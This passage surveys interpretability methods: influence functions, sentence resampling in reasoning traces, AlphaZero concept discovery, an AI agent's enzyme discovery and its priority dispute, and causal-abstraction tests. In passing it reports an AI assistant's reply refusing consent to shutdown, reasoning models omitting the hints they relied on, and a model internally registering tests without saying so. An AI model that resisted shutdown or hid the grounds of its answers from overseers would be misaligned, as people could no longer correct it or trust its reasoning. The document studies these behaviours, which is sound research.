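$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Barez and colleagues show that this estimates how the output would change if the model adjusted to $z$ while staying close to its current weights and predictions. A model retrained from scratch without $z$ might instead learn to do the task differently.

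Even with these approximations, every document needs its own gradient calculation, so researchers usually search only a sample of the training data.

### Early results on facts and procedures

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether such models splice together training passages or combine stored knowledge.

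One example was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects like Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the most influential passages included some that shared a theme with the reply but few of its words, such as a story about a man close to death in a desert and a scene with Hal, a spaceship's computer.

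Influence was also spread over many training passages, which makes it less likely that the model was copying a few of them. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, a surprising limit on how well even the larger models generalized.

Grosse and colleagues considered only the feedforward layers and expected the method to miss important changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Missing these changes is a serious problem for tracing outputs that combine knowledge, because the models trained on invented facts learned to combine them through this kind of change.

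Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual recall with reasoning in two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

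For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, they almost never contained the answer or the intermediate results, even when these appeared elsewhere in the sample. When the smaller model calculated $(7-4) \times 7$, for example, it apparently did not rely on documents that gave 21 as the answer.

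The influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or program code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. Each document usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers.

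This is good evidence that the models did not just retrieve answers, but only for a few kinds of simple mathematics. It is less clear what the models learned from the influential documents. A model might have learned the procedure from a page of formulas, or only the notation and layout of a worked solution.

### Changing the data to test the scores

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to study a later stage of training, in which models learn from worked solutions. Here $f$ was the average log-probability of correct answers. Mathematics and coding examples each helped with the other subject. Hard mathematics problems were the most useful for both, but easy coding tasks helped more with coding than hard coding tasks did.

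They tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones, and hard coding tasks with easy ones, in the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding test. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about three more correct answers.

Kou and colleagues also scored single sentences by deleting each one from a training example and recalculating the example's influence. Passages with another approach after the right answer were useful. The most influential tokens were logical connecting words in mathematics and marks of syntax in code. Influence scores can therefore identify which part of a training solution affected the model, but they do not trace the steps the model takes to solve a new problem.

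### Influence changes during training

The standard formula does not account for the order in which a model is trained on its data. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that this omission can hide an example's role. They trained a very simple network to list the properties of living things. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants before it learned to distinguish mammals from birds.

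At first, training on "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it made learning about "sparrow" harder, because the network now had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced the same pattern. Removing an example for only part of training had the largest effect when it was removed around the time its estimated influence peaked.

Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia, a family of open language models. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow after only 128 training steps, peaked around 30,000 steps and then declined. The models were known to develop the circuit for continuing such patterns at roughly the same time.

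An influence score calculated at the end of training could therefore miss a document that was essential earlier. When a method instead adds up influence over all of training, a document's early help and later harm can cancel out. Timing may matter particularly for combined knowledge, because in the experiments with invented facts, the order of training statements could determine whether a model learned to combine them.

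### Do the scores find the right documents?

A training document may get a high influence score because it shares some feature with the output other than the behaviour being studied. Most studies of large models nevertheless assume that influential documents are relevant to that behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Under the Influence* by training small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then checked whether influence functions found the removed sentences.

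To isolate the relevant property, the researchers compared each training sentence's influence on a right answer, such as "The boy hurt himself", with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

The share of the top ten sentences that were relevant varied widely. With the best method, it was up to 86% for one grammatical pattern, "there" followed by a quantifier, as in "There are few cars". For words like "himself", it was only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35% with one set of training data and 26% with the other, which came from Wikipedia.

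A sentence relevant to the fact that Paris is the capital of France would mention both names. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia data, only 19% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the researchers rescaled the scores in a way that favours very short texts.

This doesn't necessarily mean the scores were wrong. For less common names, the researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, so those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact. Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. Even a single fact may have no clear source, because a model can learn an association, or make a lucky guess, from many sentences that don't state the fact.

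Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once. They also chose properties that a model could plausibly learn from individual examples. A model may learn to combine facts only through the joint effect of several examples, which is a harder case.

### When two examples matter together

Suppose one training document gives Tesla's age at death, another names the element with atomic number 86, and a model can answer "radon" only if it has learned from both. Let $f$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either document lowers $f$ by 1, and so does removing both. Adding the two separate effects gives a drop of 2, which is twice the actual drop from removing both.

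Duplicates cause the opposite error. If two biographies give Tesla's age, removing either one alone leaves $f$ unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. The separate effects add up to zero, so a method that scores one document at a time could miss both biographies.

The standard way to score a group of examples is still to add up their individual influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the examples act together. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group $S$ is:

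$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $u_S/N$ is the estimated shift in the weights when the group is removed, and $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$. Suppose a model has one parameter, $f$ has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, and removing either of two examples shifts the parameter by 1. Each removal alone changes $f$ by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 2$. Removing both shifts the parameter by 2 and changes $f$ by $2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 6$, which exceeds the sum of the separate changes by an interaction of 2.

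Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six small combinations of model and dataset, using groups of similar examples. In all six, their method ranked the groups' effects more accurately than adding individual scores did, and it raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for training Llama 3.1 8B. The model averaged 66.9% on seven tasks, compared with 57.3% when they chose examples by adding individual scores and 63.0% when they chose at random. Adding individual scores probably did worse than random choice because many of the high-scoring examples taught the same thing.

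This is a clear improvement for finding redundant examples, but Heo and colleagues did not test the method on questions that join two facts. Applying it to such questions could be difficult. In the experiments with invented facts, models retrieved the first fact in lower layers and the second in upper layers, so an approximation that treats layers as independent, as K-FAC does, could discard the interaction that connects the two facts. There are also about 12.5 trillion possible pairs among the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues searched.

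For a small model, researchers could measure the interaction directly with four training runs: one with all the data, one without the documents about Tesla's age, one without those about element 86, and one without either set. This would show whether the model needed both sources, at least for documents chosen in advance.

### From sources to the operation

Even an accurate list of sources may not show how the model produced an output. For "radon", a quiz page at the top of the list would point to memorisation, while biographies of Tesla and copies of the periodic table would suggest that the model had combined two facts. But pages that mention only Tesla or only radon could also strengthen a shortcut between the two names, and would be hard to tell apart from the sources of a real two-step lookup.

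An influence score for the final answer also leaves out the middle step. Barez and colleagues describe a newer method, Concept Influence, that measures a training example's effect on a concept represented inside the model. Researchers could use it with $f$ measuring how strongly the model represents 86 while it answers the radon question. This might identify the documents that contributed to the middle step. Researchers would still need a swap experiment to show that the answer depended on that step.

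## Long reasoning and discoveries

A model's reasoning on the radon question is much easier to follow if the model can write before it answers. It writes that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon, so the intermediate concept appears in the text. Current AI systems produce their most original results this way, over thousands of written steps, often with tools such as databases and program code, and sometimes with hundreds of copies of a model working together. Much of the combining therefore happens in the text rather than within a single pass through the network. This is also why removing a model's active concepts does less damage when it writes out its steps.

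Attribution graphs explain one token at a time, and a model may write thousands of tokens to solve one mathematics problem. Some researchers therefore study whole sentences and ask how the final answer would change if the model had written a different sentence.

### Deleting a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They picked ten hard mathematics questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

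One question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model starts by pursuing the answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Suppose the model's next sentence proposes converting the number to decimal as a check. To measure how much that sentence matters, researchers cut the solution off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They do the same from just after the sentence, and compare the two sets of final answers:

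$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$A$ is the final answer when sentence $S_i$ stays in, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes another sentence, $T_i$, in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. If 80% of runs with the check end in 19 and 20% in 20, but 30% of runs without it end in 19 and 70% in 20, the importance is $0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$. A sentence that didn't change the distribution of answers would score 0.

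An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect by that measure. When Bogdan and colleagues used resampling instead, they found that calculations and recalled facts mattered less than plans and expressions of doubt, such as a sentence that begins with "Wait" and reopens an earlier conclusion. A likely reason is that a calculation changes the answer the model would give at that point, but the model nearly always does the calculation once it has settled on a plan.

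They also found "receiver heads" inside the model, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Plans, doubts and self-checks again received the most attention, and ablating the receiver heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later words changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things. Even so, the two methods would produce rather different maps of which sentences depend on which.

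### Facts that come back

The low scores for recalled facts are easy to misread, because a sentence can score close to zero even when the answer depends on the fact it states. If researchers delete "Tesla died at 86", for example, the model can recall his age again two sentences later and still answer "radon".

*Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up to this work, proposes a corrected importance score that compares the original answers with those from runs in which an idea appears nowhere in the text. The paper also measures the idea's resilience, the number of times researchers have to intervene to stop it from reappearing. The corrected score is better suited to studying combined knowledge because it tests whether the answer depends on a fact rather than on one particular statement of it.

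The correction can't help when a model uses a fact without writing it down. The best models can often combine two facts with no written steps, so a model could use Tesla's age even if it never appears in the text. The method also takes a lot of compute, because testing every sentence of one average solution requires more than 14,000 continuations.

### What the text leaves out

Resampling can show that a piece of reasoning affects the answer, but not that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states what produced the answer. A model could write out Tesla's age and the atomic number in the correct order even though it had already reached "radon" by recalling a memorised quiz page.

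A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that suggests one of the options. When the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models' outputs mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, though they still did better than ordinary models. Hints are convenient for testing because researchers know what they added. They don't know which stored associations may have influenced an answer, so it is much harder to count how often the reasoning leaves those out.

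Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Earlier studies cut the text short or removed steps to test whether the model needed them, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors. In the radon example, researchers would change the written age to 79 and let the model continue. If it answered "gold", the text would have determined the result, and if it answered "radon", the model would have bypassed the text. The study observed such bypassing and argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the written reasoning influences the answer. This is plausible because a model that can solve a problem in one pass has little need to write out the steps. If so, the written steps should matter most on problems too hard for one pass, which presumably include most discoveries.

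But a model can depend on the text it writes and still leave something important out of it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their descriptions of its internal activity showed that it sometimes represented the situation as a test without writing so. They confirmed these cases with other methods. Researchers studying long reasoning therefore need both the text, which gives them candidate steps, and internal methods, which they can use to look for steps the text omits.

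### New concepts from a chess program

Most of the internal methods described so far start from a concept that people already have, such as a spider or a rhyme. A discovery might involve a concept that nobody knows to look for. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the fullest attempt to extract such concepts from a superhuman system. The system was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

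AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The search keeps a record of the lines of play that AlphaZero rejected as well as the one it chose. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that satisfies:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

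Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same depth in a worse line. At every step, the concept must be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse one. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions would satisfy these conditions, so the method favours sparse ones, which have few non-zero entries.

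To check the method, the researchers applied it to strategic concepts that people had already labelled, then steered AlphaZero along the directions it found. This improved AlphaZero's choice of moves on puzzles about those concepts, and more accurate directions improved it more. AlphaZero evidently uses at least some of the directions the method finds.

To find new concepts, the researchers kept only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that they could focus on what the program had learned last. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, this training should help more than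 training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was newness. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from games by strong human players, and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They scored each concept by how much worse the human patterns were at rebuilding it:

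$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i$ are the patterns, and $k$ is the number used. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

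This score depends on the moves people play in games, which are not quite the same as what they know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because they think it is unsound or because it is too difficult to play under time pressure.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

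| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The first three attempted 12 puzzles at each stage and gained five, three and two correct answers, while the fourth attempted 16 and gained one. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the second set may have been easier for some players. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because several times one of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in the written comments and then played a different one.

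The players' comments and the games show more clearly what was new. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero's planned line first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated it to the natural square. Provoking a weakness this way is an old idea, but the follow-up is unusual. Several moves later, the weakened pawn lets AlphaZero give up its queen for two lesser pieces and simply go on developing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

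Schut and colleagues also compared the discovered concepts with ones that have human labels. They found that this concept was strongly linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. They conclude that AlphaZero's ideas often combine familiar concepts in ways that go against the principles people learn, such as bringing the king to safety early. In Boden's terms, this is closer to combination, or to exploring chess more widely, than to transformation. But these links are associations between directions, so they don't show how the network computes the new concept from the old ones.

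The task is also easier in chess than in science. AlphaZero's search shows the rejected alternatives, and a strong chess program can evaluate which line is better. Researchers have neither when a model proposes a biological hypothesis, although they can recover some of the alternatives by resampling its text.

### An enzyme system in viral DNA

A checking program can confirm every step of an AI-written proof. This shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. In biology, even establishing the value of a finding can take years, though the written record of the search may give some clues about where the finding came from.

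Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced such a finding in September. The system is found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

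*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search lasted 21.5 hours, used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, and produced 19 reports for people to read. One agent made the discovery while pursuing a tangent, when it examined the raw DNA around an unusual enzyme and remarked that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and checked known systems and published research for anything similar.

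Some evidence from inside the model supports the agent's remark that it detected the pattern in the sequence itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues attribute the recognition of the repeats to internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. The paper's six authors are all at Anthropic, and one of them, Emmanuel Ameisen, was also first author of *Circuit Tracing*.

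The DNA was in the model's input, however, so the model could detect the repeats without stored knowledge of this system. Stored knowledge matters more for the next step, recognising that an array like this is unusual beside this kind of enzyme and worth pursuing. A signal that responds to repetition explains why the model noticed the array, but not why it judged it important.

### Who found it first?

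Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. It had published none of this, but it had used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

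He told CNN that the two results are "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

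Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. In its announcement, it acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claims the array and the partner gene as new. The company says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report is a little more qualified. It describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

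Other biologists are divided over how much credit the model deserves. Ilya Finkelstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin whom Recul quotes, thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, thinks the change is real because the agent started from a broad instruction and decided for itself which parts of the data were important.

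The public evidence fits an independent discovery reasonably well. A careful reader could have found the repeats in the database, and the agent's transcript and internal signals both point to the DNA as the source. But neither rules out a contribution from training. A model that had learned something from Mestre's drafts might look more closely at the right stretch of DNA without explaining why in its written reasoning. The most direct check would be to search the training data for the drafts, which only Anthropic can do. If the drafts were there, influence functions could estimate whether they made the agent more likely to follow up the repeats.

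Anthropic could also apply resampling to the search by restarting the decisive session 100 times from just before the agent read the DNA. This would show how reliably the model notices the array and follows it up. The 949 sessions averaged about 227,000 tokens, so the restarts would take at most a few tens of millions of tokens if that session was about average in length. Repeating the test with a model trained before Mestre's team began sharing its work would be more informative about the dispute. If the older model also picked out the array, the drafts would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

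## How an explanation of a new output is tested

At least two accounts of the enzyme discovery fit the public evidence. The agent may have noticed the repeats from the DNA alone, or something it learned in training may have led it to them. Explanations of much simpler outputs have the same problem. Researchers can usually find an account that fits what a model did, so it matters which tests the account has passed.

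### Four tests

The easiest test to pass is necessity: if researchers remove the part that supposedly produced an output, the output should fail. Suppose they claim that certain attention heads carry "Texas" when a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They would ablate those heads and calculate a score that Barez and colleagues define as:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{part removed})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

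$M$ measures performance, such as the probability of the right answer. If removing the heads lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. But the heads might have a much more general role, such as processing the question, and removing them would then worsen many other answers too. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect on unrelated tasks and comparing it with the effect of removing randomly chosen parts of the same size.

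Sufficiency is the reverse test. Researchers keep only the proposed circuit, meaning the components and connections that supposedly do the work, and replace all other activity with activity from a "corrupted" prompt. Here, that could be the same question with an invented city in place of Dallas. They then measure how much of the model's normal preference for the right answer the circuit recovers:

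$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{corrupted})} = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

In this example, $m$ is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Its value is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the corrupted run and 3.3 for the circuit alone, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the full model and the corrupted run. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and few are small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

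The recovery score becomes unreliable when the full and corrupted runs have similar scores. If they scored 0.6 and 0.5, a circuit that scored 0.8 would have a recovery of 3. The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which part of the computation is tested. Replacing the city with an invented one tests how the model finds the state, while asking for the state's largest city instead of its capital tests how the model uses the word "capital".

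Counterfactual control is a harder test because researchers have to predict a specific new answer. Replacing "Texas" with "California" passed by producing "Sacramento", and replacing a spider with an ant passed by producing "6". Merely damaging the model would be very unlikely to produce those answers.

The most demanding test is to use the explanation to predict the model's behavior on cases that weren't used to build it. Researchers settle on an explanation of how the model answers the Dallas question, then use it to predict what the model will do with other cities, wordings or languages. An explanation that depends on incidental details of the original prompts should fail this test, even if it passed the others.

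### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory as a common framework for many existing methods, including patching, steering and circuit analysis. The central requirement is that the algorithm and the network still give the same answer when researchers alter both in matching ways.

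*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes match, then whether the faces match, and then whether the two results are the same. In the paper's small example network, two neurons have equal values exactly when the shapes match, so this pair of neurons corresponds to the algorithm's first check.

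An interchange intervention uses two inputs to test whether a network's activity corresponds to the steps of an algorithm. In this example, the algorithm checks whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, then answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Input A has two circles and two smiling faces, so the answer is "yes". Input B has a circle, a square, a smiling face and a frowning one, so the answer is also "yes". Researchers run the algorithm on A but replace the result of its face check with the result from B. The algorithm now has matching shapes and mismatched faces, so it answers "no". Researchers then run the network on A and patch in the activity from B that supposedly stores the face check. The network should also answer "no". If the patch had carried over B's final answer instead, the network would have answered "yes".

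Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Because language models spread concepts over many neurons, a method called distributed alignment search learns which directions in the model's activity to exchange:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_A + Q^\top Q\,h_B$$

The rows of $Q$ are the learned directions. The new vector takes its component along those directions from input B and everything else from input A. Training adjusts $Q$ until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

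For the radon question, replacing Tesla's age with Kant's should change the answer to "gold". The two-step algorithm also implies that some replacements should not change the answer. If researchers patch in the age from a question about someone else who died at 86, the answer should still be "radon". Barez and colleagues describe a method called causal scrubbing, which systematically makes replacements that should leave the answer the same.

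### Many explanations can pass

An explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

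Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with its neurons' activity. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of one simple behaviour. They also worked in the other direction, starting with only two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. They found 159 places where one or the other matched perfectly under interchange interventions.

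The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 in networks with five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but still far more than one.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check whether the same is true there. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

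Several explanations can be acceptable if they all predict and control the model equally well. That position is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's answers. It is less satisfactory for determining which stored knowledge the model used, since one circuit might pass through the intermediate concept and another might not.

### When the mapping does the work

Allowing complicated mappings between the network and the algorithm creates a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the mapping, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further conditions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can still lead to any of the possible outputs. A powerful enough mapping can then identify the input, compute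 the algorithm's answer, and set the layer's activity to produce that answer.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. In a model with 410 million weights, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

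With linear mappings, which can rotate the model's activity but not bend it, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also contribute something the model doesn't have.

The flexible mapping did fail one test: its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. It had apparently learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general procedure in the model.

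Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but reply that a mapping can satisfy the definition without being a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, she should also solve it with shapes and arrows. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this, but one based on the parts the system uses might.

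Restricting researchers to linear mappings is a practical way to rule out the most contrived cases, and it has worked well for many concepts in language models. But the restriction could hide real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite work on small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear method would miss.

### Unused pathways and hidden substitutes

Like steering, patching can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether distributed alignment search produces misleading explanations by activating such "dormant pathways".

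Patching can make a direction appear to carry information that it does not carry in ordinary use. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 0 for Texas and 1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, though changing it would affect later layers. Researchers patch along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. Replacing the Texas vector's component along that direction with California's changes $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The change in the second number affects later layers and could change the answer to "Sacramento", although in ordinary use neither number carries the state to the answer.

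Taking all patched values from real runs offers some protection, which is one reason researchers prefer patching to adding noise. But mixing values from different ordinary runs still puts the model in an unusual state. The method's defenders reply that its explanations still let researchers predict and control what the model does. That may be enough for steering a model, but it doesn't establish how the model combined its knowledge when nobody intervened. Checking whether the patched vector resembles those in ordinary runs would help.

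Redundancy can cause ablation to miss components that matter. If two attention heads both carry "Texas" and either is enough to produce the answer "Austin", each has a necessity score of 0, even though removing both might reduce the probability of "Austin" to almost nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, which makes strict necessity hard to establish. Testing components in groups would reveal the pair, but the number of possible groups soon becomes too large to test. A sufficiency test is useful alongside ablation because each head would pass it if the rest of its pathway were intact.

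### Controls and shared benchmarks

The results on random networks suggest a simple control: applying the same method to an untrained copy of the model. If the method produces an equally good explanation there, the explanation is weak evidence of what the trained model learned. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds and reworded prompts, and reporting the cases where it fails.

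Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose favourable examples. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It fixes the corrupted prompts in advance and keeps part of the test data private. For the name task, the private part contains names and objects that are not in the public data, so a mapping that had memorised particular names should fail.

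One part of the benchmark scores circuits by recovery. The whole model always has a recovery of 1, so a single score means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues therefore test circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and calculate two totals:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Here $f(k)$ is the recovery of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections. The first total is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the second measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might have a recovery of 1.2, which would improve the first total but worsen the second, because the full model includes those components. The second is more relevant to explaining an output, since anything that hindered the model is part of how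 it produced the answer.

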